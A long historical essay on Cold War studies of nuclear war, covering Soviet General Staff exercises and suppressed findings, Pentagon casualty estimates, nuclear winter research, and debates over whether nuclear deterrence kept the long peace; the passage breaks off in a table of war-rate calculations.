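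Military writing of the period was confident about nuclear war. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy* (1962) treated it as something a country could prepare for and win. In Danilevich's account, plans from these years had Soviet armies advancing through Europe by 40 to 100 kilometres a day behind nuclear strikes and finishing the operation within ten days. Planners could expect this only if they assumed that Soviet forces would destroy NATO's nuclear weapons before NATO used them.

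Tsygichko took part in a study that undermined this confidence. Each year from 1964 to 1966, the General Staff put real missiles in silos at the Semipalatinsk test site and set off charges in the ground at distances from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. An explosion within a kilometre would very probably disable the missile, and in some soils the shock from that distance pushed the silo three metres out of the ground. One warhead would typically disable two silos that stood less than two kilometres apart.

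After a briefing in 1966, the military leadership ordered silos to be rebuilt farther apart where possible, and began work on mobile missiles. It also adopted a policy of launching as soon as it was clear that American missiles were on their way, although preparing its own missiles still took too long for this to work.

The Soviet analysts also used the tests to infer American intentions. They assumed that American scientists had run similar experiments and knew how vulnerable silos were. Satellite photographs appeared to show American silos that were close together and poorly protected from above. The General Staff concluded that the United States did not expect its missiles to survive an attack, and therefore meant to fire them first. The tests on Soviet silos were sound, but this conclusion was false. Minuteman silos were several kilometres apart, and McNamara had favoured them because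 he thought they could survive.

### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the treaty

President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued that missile defences would only lead both sides to build more missiles. According to McNamara's later account, Kosygin turned red in the face, pounded the table and said that defence was moral and offence immoral.

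Many Americans took this as proof that Soviet leaders did not understand mutual deterrence. But the American Joint Chiefs had made a similar case for defence to Johnson six months earlier, and Kosygin was not looking for a way to fight a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites Soviet witnesses who said that he strongly opposed both preemption and launching on warning, and would not let anyone even discuss them.

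Over the next five years the Soviet government moved towards McNamara's position on missile defence. Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev as party leader in 1964, relied heavily on the advice of Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in missile defence and favoured arms control and missiles that could survive an attack. In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, which prevented either country from building a defence that would protect most of its people. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site.

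The treaty is consistent with a Soviet belief in MAD, but also with a simpler motive. The Soviet Union had a small and not very capable missile defence system around Moscow and had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, told Soviet legislators in 1972 that the treaty did not limit research into defending the country against missiles. The Soviet government accepted vulnerability to missiles as a fact, at least for the time being, but signing the treaty doesn't show that it thought vulnerability was desirable.

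### Brezhnev and the button

In the early 1970s the General Staff held three exercises on the effects of a strategic nuclear war that began with an American first strike. Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko attended the last, in 1972, where officers presented the results of their computer models.

In the models, the United States used 70 per cent of its strategic arsenal. The attack would reduce the Soviet armed forces to a thousandth of their previous strength, from several million people to a few thousand. It would kill eighty million citizens, about a third of the population, and destroy 85 per cent of industry. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose. The deaths and industrial losses both exceeded the levels that McNamara had guessed would deter the Soviet Union. The officers added that Soviet retaliation would do even more harm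 to the United States.

Danilevich said Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified". The exercise included the launch of three real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. Danilevich was standing beside Grechko, who was next to Brezhnev. He remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times, "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

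This account relies on one man's recollection in September 1992, twenty years after the event. When he described the exercise again that December, he named Nikolai Podgorny, the formal head of state, and did not mention Kosygin. He also gave different military losses: all of the ground forces, the navy and the non-strategic aircraft, and 80 per cent of the strategic aircraft. He put the radiation at 400 to 3,000 roentgens. In both versions the leaders were shocked and almost nothing was left of the armed forces, but the precise numbers are less reliable than this general picture.

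The exercise is also weak evidence that a study changed Brezhnev's mind. Danilevich said in 1990 that Brezhnev became nervous in exercises at the mere thought of nuclear weapons, and trembled when he had to decide whether to use them. The briefing may have deepened a fear he already had.

The exercise also covered only a US first strike. The most important question for deterrence is what would happen if the Soviet Union struck first, since that is what a Soviet leader tempted to attack would need to know. According to Burr and Savranskaya, a Defence Ministry study in 1968 had found that the Soviet Union could not win even with a first strike. The surviving accounts do not record whether Brezhnev ever heard that result.

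### Buried results and kinder models

The interview record supports the report that the General Staff suppressed the 1972 findings. Danilevich said that all of the study's results "were buried". He said he wrote the summary himself and that it was never published because it was considered too damaging to morale and resolve.

He also confirmed that later models understated the damage. For example, planners assumed that some warheads would fail to explode or would miss, and that fewer would burst at ground level, which produces the most fallout. Such assumptions can be legitimate, since real warheads do fail, and American planners allowed for this too. But Danilevich said that the purpose was to soften the study's effect on decision makers, and that the lower estimates made people somewhat more willing to fight a nuclear war until the early or middle 1980s.

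Tsygichko described a separate case to Hines and colleagues, in which his institute modelled a war in Europe in 1972 and 1973. It found that even a basic plan to hit every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons would contaminate the Warsaw Pact's own armies and territory, because the prevailing winds blow east. In another calculation, the modellers tried to find how small a nuclear exchange would have to be for a Soviet front, a group of several armies, to keep advancing. They began with each side using 20 per cent of the weapons available at that level and worked downwards. Even at 2 per cent, where they stopped, all movement ceased for two days while the surviving commanders assessed whether they could go on.

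The General Staff spent six months checking the model and confirmed its results. Tsygichko then briefed General Viktor Kulikov, the chief of the General Staff, who ordered him to change his conclusions or retire. He refused and kept his job, but the staff classified the findings so highly that field commanders never saw them. Maps used in exercises still showed fallout as balloon shapes that an army could drive around. Tsygichko also said that the Defence Ministry and the Central Committee ignored a memorandum on contamination and climate, written a decade before American scientists made nuclear winter famous.

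He believed that Kulikov and the other senior generals knew the findings were correct. Admitting that nuclear war could not be won would have contradicted Marxist-Leninist dogma, weakened the case for more missiles, and threatened the jobs of thousands of officers. His testimony supports Danilevich's claim of suppression, but the two men had worked together closely, so they were not fully independent witnesses.

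These accounts are evidence against a simple version of the idea that studies of nuclear war deter it. The 1972 exercise seems to have frightened the political leaders into avoiding the subject. Danilevich said they never took part in another such exercise or really asked what the planners were doing. The planners concluded from the terrible results of being hit first that they should strike first, with as much of the force as possible. Hickey's 1959 study had pushed American officers in the same direction.

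The results did not restrain Soviet spending either. Danilevich said that nobody considered the consequences of using the weapons when deciding how many to build. Because the findings were secret, they could not reassure Washington that Soviet leaders were afraid.

Still, the leaders' fear may have mattered more than the military's plans. A Soviet first strike would have required an order from the political leadership, and Brezhnev was very unlikely to give one. Danilevich also described a study that he said did restrain Fidel Castro. In the early 1980s Castro urged Moscow to take a harder line with the United States, up to possible nuclear strikes. He changed his position considerably after the General Staff explained what the fallout from a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba.

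### Did Moscow accept MAD?

In 1977 Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, published an article in *Commentary* called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". The year before, he had led Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA invited to challenge its estimates of the Soviet threat. Pipes pointed to Soviet military books about victory, the civil defence programme and the growing force of heavy missiles. Burr and Savranskaya quote his claim that Soviet strategists thought the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society".

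Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, answered the following year in *International Security*. He found that Soviet officers discussed mutual deterrence as a reality in the General Staff's restricted journal, *Military Thought*. He thought they prepared to fight a nuclear war in case deterrence failed, as American officers did, and that they talked of victory partly for reasons of morale and ideology.

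The interviews mostly support Garthoff. Tsygichko said that the Politburo accepted deterrence in practice from 1965, while calling it false and immoral in public. He also said that the General Staff had no working definition of victory, and that officers hoped at most that some pocket of civilisation, perhaps in Siberia, would survive to rebuild the country. In an interview printed in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff from 1984, said that the side attacking first would win militarily but that "in practical terms neither side would win."

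Danilevich's evidence is more mixed. He said at one point that by the 1970s the General Staff saw no chance of surviving a nuclear exchange, and at another that it believed survival possible until the early 1980s. He said that planners intended a first strike after 1972, but also that nobody ever seriously thought of one. When Hines asked directly about MAD, he agreed that each side could inflict unacceptable damage on the other under any conditions. But he called this a theoretical conclusion, because war might turn out differently from the calculations. He said both countries kept improving their weapons because they feared that.

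He was clearer about when the plans changed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the General Staff gave up preemption and planned only to launch after detecting an attack or to retaliate after suffering one. By then it had missiles that could be launched within minutes, satellites that could detect a launch, and better-protected forces. It had also concluded that even a very successful first strike would leave the United States with enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union. Danilevich estimated that a tenth of the US arsenal would be enough. Each country had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads by the early 1980s, so a tenth would be about 1,000, well above the number McNamara had required, although many of the newer warheads were smaller.

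Danilevich said the General Staff summed up its position as a policy of deterrence with a strategy of overwhelming destruction. Much the same was true of the United States, whose war plan had never matched its talk of assured destruction. A Soviet analyst who applied Pipes's method to American war plans could have concluded that Washington also expected to fight and win. Moscow accepted MAD as a fact, reluctantly and in stages, but never chose to leave American forces unthreatened, as a policy of MAD would have required.

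### How Washington misread Moscow

According to Burr and Savranskaya, the BDM study found that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and had underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, an essay on the agency's estimates, also describes a tendency to see Soviet aims as mainly or even exclusively offensive. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames early Cold War analysts for projecting American preferences onto Soviet leaders. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, repeatedly wrote that nuclear war was inherently unstable. Yet FitzGerald, in *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation*, found that some Western analysts still portrayed him as a believer in fighting one.

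The missile build-up was some of the best evidence for the alarming view, but the BDM study attributes it to the arms industry. Soviet manufacturers had enough political power to keep producing missiles that the armed forces had not asked for, and design bureaus competed to build several types for the same task. If this is right, the size of the arsenal was weak evidence of Soviet intentions. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that the manufacturers had mattered so much.

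American officials came to think a preemptive Soviet strike was improbable, but the interviews suggest that it remained an option until 1980. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, said that the General Staff expected to notice if NATO crews attached warheads to missiles or loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. If NATO was preparing to launch, Soviet forces would try to fire first. An American president who ordered such steps only to show resolve might therefore have provoked a Soviet attack.

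All this testimony may be unreliable because the Soviet witnesses had just lost the Cold War, had reasons to present themselves as cautious professionals, and were remembering events from up to thirty years earlier. Several disagreed with each other, and many of the records are notes rather than transcripts. But the witnesses also admitted things that reflected badly on them, including the suppressed studies and the plans to strike first. Former American officials whom Hines interviewed, among them James Schlesinger, a Secretary of Defense in the 1970s, generally agreed that Soviet leaders had believed in deterrence and avoided risks.

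Akhromeev thought that each side had badly misread the other's intentions. He had distrusted the Americans until 1988, when he met the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and decided that they were thoughtful and responsible.

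## When studies of nuclear war became public, 1974 to 1991

Governments had done most of their calculations about nuclear war in secret, so a minister or a general could hide an unwelcome result, and few outsiders could catch a mistake. This began to change in the United States in 1974, when James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that a nuclear attack on American missiles might kill relatively few civilians, and some senators asked to see his calculations.

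### Options short of destroying cities

Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the SIOP a week after taking office in January 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) describes a plan with five options, the smallest of which required about 3,200 weapons by 1971. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called the plan the "horror strategy". He thought no opponent would believe that a president would carry it out over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East, and he spent five years pressing the Pentagon for smaller options.

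On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which told the military to plan limited nuclear options. These were attacks with a few weapons on selected targets, meant to show resolve and restraint and to end a war early. If they failed, the large attacks remained an option. Guidance that April called for moderate damage to about 70 per cent of the Soviet or Chinese economic base that supported war, so that the enemy could not soon recover.

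Several officials had doubted in private that a nuclear war could stay limited. A Pentagon study found that American command centres could carry out a prepared attack but were unlikely to survive long enough to run a limited war. General John Meyer, who led Strategic Air Command, doubted that Moscow would see an attack as limited if it involved more than a few missiles. William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that the Soviets might escalate because of a misunderstanding.

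Schlesinger defended the policy publicly in his annual report of March 1974. In *Strategic Forces*, Schlesinger (1974) wrote that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would destroy Soviet cities in response to a limited attack on military targets. He wanted the United States to respond in proportion to the provocation and hold its assured destruction force in reserve. This was McNamara's no-cities strategy on a smaller scale. Schlesinger denied wanting a disarming first strike, which he said neither country could achieve.

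His argument depended on the claim that an attack on military targets would kill far fewer people than an attack on cities. Until then, the public had no official figures with which to test that claim.

### How 800,000 deaths became 18 million

The physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel took part in the dispute that followed. In *Limited Nuclear War* (1976), they recount that Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee in March 1974 to expect "hundreds of thousands" of civilian deaths from such an attack. Senator Clifford Case asked for the basis of this figure. Schlesinger returned on 11 September for a session that the Senate later published as *Briefing on counterforce attacks*. According to the computer calculations he brought, a Soviet attack with a one-megaton warhead on each of the 1,054 American missile silos would kill about 800,000 people, provided that Americans had extensive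 shelters and used them.

Congress had recently created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on technical questions, and the senators asked the office to review the figures. Its panel, on which Drell served, reported in February 1975 that the estimates were "substantially too low". The panel also noticed that the imagined attack did not seem designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, and asked the Pentagon to estimate what the attack would achieve. This mattered because a low death toll would mean little if no Soviet planner would choose that attack.

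Most silos stood in thinly populated country, so fallout would kill more civilians than blast. The death toll therefore depended heavily on how high the warheads exploded. A warhead exploding at the surface vaporises thousands of tons of soil, which mixes with the radioactive debris and comes down within about a day over hundreds of miles. One that explodes about 1,000 feet up can destroy a silo about as well and produces much less local fallout. The Pentagon calculated that surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths. An attacker might still prefer surface bursts, because they don't have to be placed so precisely.

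Wind mattered nearly as much. In one Pentagon calculation, an attack killed three times as many people with typical March winds as with typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel showed why with a hypothetical attack of two one-megaton surface bursts on each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With an average wind of 20 miles an hour, fallout would kill people indoors as far away as the border of Illinois and Indiana. At 60 miles an hour, it would kill people indoors as far away as Virginia.

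Shelter was the assumption that depended most on how people behaved. If the radioactive products of one megaton of fission lie evenly over 1,000 square miles of flat ground, the radiation ten hours after the explosion is about 250 rems an hour. (A rem measures the biological effect of radiation, and 450 rems within a few days kills about half of those exposed.) For the first six months the rate falls about sixteenfold with every tenfold increase in time, so after *t* hours it is roughly

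250 × (*t*/10)^−1.2 rems an hour.

By this formula, someone in the open when the fallout arrives at ten hours receives 450 rems in about two hours. The ground floor of a house keeps out two-thirds of the radiation, so the same dose takes about eight hours. A good basement lets in only a fortieth and may save people who stay inside. Drell and von Hippel calculated that people would still have a quarter of the total dose to receive after 40 days. The Pentagon had assumed that about 60 per cent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, and that everyone would remain sheltered for 30 days. When its analysts halved the assumed protection, estimated deaths rose by more than half.

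If these effects simply multiply, and the first estimate made the favourable assumption in each case, then surface bursts, March winds and half the protection would raise the estimate from 800,000 deaths to about 14 million (800,000 × 4 × 3 × 1.5) with the same number of warheads.

In July 1975 the Pentagon published new estimates that assumed heavier attacks, March winds and a quarter less protection from fallout. It also estimated how many silos each attack would destroy.

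| Soviet attack | American dead | Silos destroyed | Silos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton warhead per silo (the 1974 estimate) | 800,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo | 5.6 million | 42% | 611 |
| Two 3-megaton warheads per silo | 18.3 million | 80% | 211 |
| Two 1-megaton warheads per silo, and attacks on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% | 453 |

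Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack with few casualties would achieve little, and that one heavy enough to matter would kill millions and still leave the other side with an overwhelming force to retaliate. Their argument weakened both Schlesinger's case and the alarm about a Soviet first strike. They also feared that accurate American warheads would give Moscow a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis.

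Schlesinger could still reply that eighteen million deaths are far fewer than a hundred million, and that a president whose missiles were under attack might want some response other than destroying Soviet cities. His critics agreed that small strikes should be possible, but pointed out that the United States could already make them against airfields or naval bases. They objected to new weapons for destroying silos, and to the suggestion that a war fought with them would be tolerable.

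The argument was now public. In April 1976, a congressional committee held a hearing on *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War*. Gerard Smith, who had protested about the 1958 war plan in a secret memorandum, contributed to the hearing's published record.

### A directive to fight more flexibly

The search for limited options continued despite public criticism. In 1977, President Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, complained that most of the options planners had produced since NSDM-242 were still massive. A Pentagon review led by Leon Sloss then concluded that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war, and that American plans should deny them any hope of it. Later testimony from Soviet officers suggests that the first conclusion was exaggerated.

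On 25 July 1980, Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which set out what he called a "countervailing strategy" (Carter, 1980, *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*). The first American response would mainly target Soviet forces and the centres that controlled them. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), the directive's drafters imagined a war lasting days or weeks. Satellites and other sensors would find Soviet armies on the move, American forces would fire at them, and the sensors would then check the damage.

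Carter's advisers disagreed about what would deter Soviet leaders. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, said that the threat to the Soviet population was the strongest deterrent. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, put more weight on threats to Soviet forces and to the leaders themselves. Neither side had strong evidence, because the interviews with Soviet officers would not take place for another decade.

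Newspapers reported the directive within two weeks of its signing. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end a war if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres. The White House had left out Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as Secretary of State, and he learned of the directive from the press. As a senator in 1974, he had credited Schlesinger in *Counterforce Strategy* with helping to start a national debate about nuclear strategy. The reporters missed one provision, a prepared option to launch American missiles on warning of an attack, which members of Brzezinski's own staff considered very dangerous.

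President Reagan replaced PD-59 with a similar directive in October 1981. These documents had less effect than their critics feared or their drafters hoped, and the war plan barely followed the strategy that the public had been debating. In *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, Burr (2020) writes that the planners in Omaha worked without reference to the guidance on limited options until the mid-1980s, when Pentagon civilians gained some control over them.

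### What could not be calculated

The senators wanted a fuller study than the first review by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had corrected Schlesinger. In their request, a letter printed by the OTA, they credited that review with "substantially improved analyses" by the Pentagon. The new study was *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Unlike in a net evaluation, its staff ignored military results and examined only what would happen to civilians. The advisers included Drell; Donald Brennan, who had made "MAD" an insult; and a retired Air Force general.

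The staff examined four kinds of attack, each in both directions.

| Attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles or bombers | About 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviet citizens |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | From about 1 million to 20 million Americans, or to more than 10 million Soviet citizens |
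| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 70 to 160 million Americans, or 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population |

The refinery attack shows that the harm depends on much more than the number of missiles. Ten Soviet missiles, each with ten warheads, would destroy 64 per cent of American refining capacity. Soviet capacity was more concentrated, so ten American missiles would destroy 73 per cent of it. They would kill fewer people, however, because the American warheads were smaller and Soviet refineries tended to be farther from housing.

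The OTA staff thought the effects they could not calculate were at least as important as those they could. Nobody knew how many people would die from fires, untreated injuries or cold during the following winter. After a large attack, survivors would have to restore production before they used up their stocks and wore out their machines. If they failed, each year would be poorer than the one before. To convey effects that could not be shown in tables, the office commissioned a short story about life in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a nuclear war that had spared the city.

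The OTA staff thought that uncertainty about the effects of a nuclear war probably helped to deter one, even though uncertainty usually weakens a forecast. A leader considering a limited attack could be sure that even the best result would be terrible, and could not rule out one many times worse. This qualifies Nye's image of the crystal ball, because leaders could be deterred without a clear view of a nuclear war, as long as every outcome they could foresee was bad enough.

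### From burning cities to failed harvests

Four years later a group of American scientists described the effects of smoke from a nuclear war, which government planners had ignored because they had mostly left fire out of their estimates. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from burning forests and fuel could darken much of the northern hemisphere. A second group came to the subject through volcanoes. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explained that he, James Pollack and Brian Toon had calculated how much volcanic dust cools the Earth, and that their results agreed well with measurements. They then joined Richard Turco, who had long studied nuclear explosions, to study the effects of a nuclear war.

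Nuclear explosions over cities set fire to buildings, fuel, plastics and asphalt. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight far more strongly than dust does, and their heat carries it several miles up. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, so both rise further, in some cases into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for months or years. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Winter* describes several hundred million tons of smoke and soot forming a belt around the northern hemisphere.

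The loss of light is steeper than the quantity of smoke suggests. If a smoke layer has an optical depth of τ, the fraction of direct overhead sunlight that gets through it is

e^−τ.

At an optical depth (τ) of 2, about 14 per cent of sunlight gets through the smoke. Twice as much smoke raises τ to 4 and lets through less than 2 per cent. Soot also lets much of the ground's heat escape upwards, so the surface loses warmth without receiving its usual sunlight. Land cools quickly, while the oceans cool slowly. Crops then fail in the shorter, colder growing season, sometimes at temperatures well above freezing. For example, a few cold nights at the wrong stage of growth can ruin a rice harvest.

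Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, known from their initials as TTAPS, published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that 100 megatons could have severe effects if it burned enough city centres. Sagan (1983) therefore argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, to a small percentage of their size then.

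The publicity came before the paper. Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October, and a large conference in Washington opened the next day. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one promoter of the findings as saying that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada needed another story. Critics could fairly complain that the public had heard the conclusion before most scientists could examine the method.

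### Checking the cold

TTAPS used a simple model of a single column of air. It treated land and ocean separately, so winds could not carry heat from the sea to the land, and it used sunlight averaged over the year. *Climate and Smoke*, a later review by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates.

In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing centre in Moscow, also found severe cooling over the continents, using a coarse three-dimensional model with only two layers of atmosphere. This openness was a marked change from the 1970s, when the Soviet General Staff had kept its own findings secret. But the work was not a fully independent check, because the model descended from an American one and the researchers relied on similar assumptions about smoke.

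Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a more detailed model that included oceans, seasons and the removal of smoke by rain. Their 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs* estimated that summer temperatures across the northern mid-latitudes would fall by about 10 to 15°C, much less than TTAPS had estimated, and for weeks instead of months. They thought "nuclear fall" a better description than nuclear winter, and judged the most apocalyptic global conclusions extremely improbable. They also thought Sagan's argument for drastic cuts was now much weaker, because it relied on a threshold that the newer models did not support. They still expected a war to seriously damage agriculture far from the fighting.

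SCOPE, a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, brought together about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries to assess the effects of nuclear war, and published their findings in two volumes in 1985 and 1986. They found that even a milder nuclear winter might be a disaster, because a fall of a few degrees during the growing season could destroy harvests. Countries that depended on imported food and fertiliser would suffer even without any change in climate. More people might starve in countries that had no part in the war than would die from the explosions.

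Public criticism raised some estimates of nuclear war's effects and lowered others. Outsiders' questions had led the Pentagon to raise its estimate from 800,000 deaths to as many as 18.3 million, partly because it now considered heavier attacks. Other outsiders reduced the TTAPS estimate of cooling by roughly half. Neither correction would have been likely if the original work had stayed secret. The remaining dispute was mostly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody could test without a war. Researchers returned to it with better models after 2000.

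### What Reagan saw

Ronald Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the TTAPS paper. Thomas Reed, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later described a war game in March 1982 in which the president watched red dots, each marking a Soviet warhead, spread over a map until they covered the United States. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a vast missile defence that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

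On 10 October 1983 Reagan saw an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about the nuclear destruction of Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. On 18 November, two days before about 100 million Americans watched the film, he received a briefing on the war plan and called the briefing "a most sobering experience". In his 1990 memoirs he wrote that parts of it resembled the film, and that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was winnable and he "thought they were crazy".

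Reagan's diary entries are better evidence than exists for most presidents, because he wrote them at the time. But they show that the film and the briefing strengthened a belief he had already stated in public. His own conclusion from the fear was to keep a strong deterrent and build a defence. Intelligence reports that autumn gave him further reason for concern, because they suggested that Soviet leaders were afraid of an American attack. In the same diary entry that mentions the briefing, he wrote that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

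President Reagan also discussed nuclear winter in an interview with The New York Times in February 1985. He compared it to the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century, and said that a war might leave no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. In a report to Congress a month later, the Pentagon accepted that severe effects were possible, but concluded that they supported the administration's existing policies, including missile defence.

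In *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, the psychiatrist Jerome Frank (1986) argued that marches by millions of people and many medical and academic papers had had no appreciable effect on the arms race. He wrote that leaders rise by mastering fear and tend to dismiss those who appeal to it as cowards and sentimentalists. He also blamed the soldiers, officials and companies that back every new weapon. Frank was largely right about procurement, but his description of leaders does not fit Reagan well.

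### Geneva and after

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. Their joint statement of 21 November used Reagan's words that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and both governments promised not to seek military superiority. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had formally agreed on the central finding of thirty years of secret studies. Both governments had already expressed this view in public. Reagan had used the sentence since 1982, and Brezhnev had said in 1981 that it was madness to count on victory in a nuclear war.

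In 2000 Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us". The scientists' influence is plausible because Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who led the Soviet side of a satellite discussion at the 1983 Washington conference, became one of his advisers on arms control. But Gorbachev was speaking fifteen years after he came to power, and he had an interest in remembering his policy as a moral choice.

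Gorbachev also had a strong economic motive. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Western estimates put military spending at 15 per cent of national output or more. According to notes kept at the time by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned the Politburo in October 1986 that the country would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its abilities. This economic pressure explains the timing of Soviet concessions better than climate models do. But the economy had also been stagnating under Brezhnev, who went on building missiles, so Gorbachev's own convictions must have played a part. Soviet economic weakness also does not explain why Reagan, who had been raising American military spending, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether at Reykjavik that month.

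The negotiators of the arms treaties that followed evidently did not use Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter, which suggests that the scientists' influence was limited. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the START treaty, which limited each country to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Meeting Sagan's threshold would have required cuts many times deeper.

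## Did fear of nuclear war keep the great powers at peace?

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after signing the START treaty with the United States. The two countries had studied nuclear war for forty years and never fought one. Leaders on both sides had feared such a war, but that does not show that their fear prevented it.

### Two explanations for the same peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986. He gave nuclear weapons part of the credit, along with spy satellites, which made a surprise attack harder to hide, and the relative simplicity of a world with only two main powers. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, gave nuclear weapons more of the credit. From 1981 he argued that their slow spread to more countries might be a good thing. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes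 his view that merely having nuclear weapons induces "caution in any state".

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, explained that nuclear weapons meant winning a war no longer kept a country safe. In earlier wars, an army that was winning could usually protect its own country, but two nuclear powers can each destroy the other whoever is winning. Jervis expected crises between such powers to be rare and neither side to press an advantage very far.

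John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had both done well out of the Second World War, and neither had much to gain from a third. In his view, Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions abroad rather than by invading the West, and everyone in power after 1945 remembered what a long conventional war was like. Mueller granted that a nuclear war would be worse, but he compared the difference to jumping from the fiftieth floor instead of the fifth, since anyone who finds life at all satisfying will do neither. In a later article on the Cato Institute's website, he called the belief that nuclear deterrence had prevented a third world war "less history than fable".

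An obvious difficulty for Mueller's argument is that the First World War had also been terrible, yet Europe fought again 21 years later. He replied that nearly everyone except Hitler had learned the lesson of 1918. But a government can start a conventional war in the hope of winning quickly, as Germany did against France in 1940. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, leaders had no doubt about what nuclear weapons would do, so they were less tempted by clever plans for surprising the enemy. The same work concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without them.

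Both explanations predict peace between Washington and Moscow, so we can't use that peace to choose between them, but their predictions differ for other countries. If Mueller is right, contented countries should stay at peace with or without nuclear weapons, and countries with serious grievances against each other should keep fighting after both have acquired them. If Waltz and Jervis are right, those enemies should become noticeably more careful once each can retaliate.

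### How surprising are eighty years without a great-power war?

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the peace proves. Suppose that wars begin independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ a year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of no war in *t* years is then

e^−λt.

The answer depends on which wars we count when estimating how often major powers fought each other before 1945. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides, nine of which began before 1945. Only two of the nine, the world wars, drew in all the major powers and many other countries.

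| Wars that set the rate | Number, 1816 to 1945 | Expected in 80 years | Chance of none in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any war with major powers on both sides | 9 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
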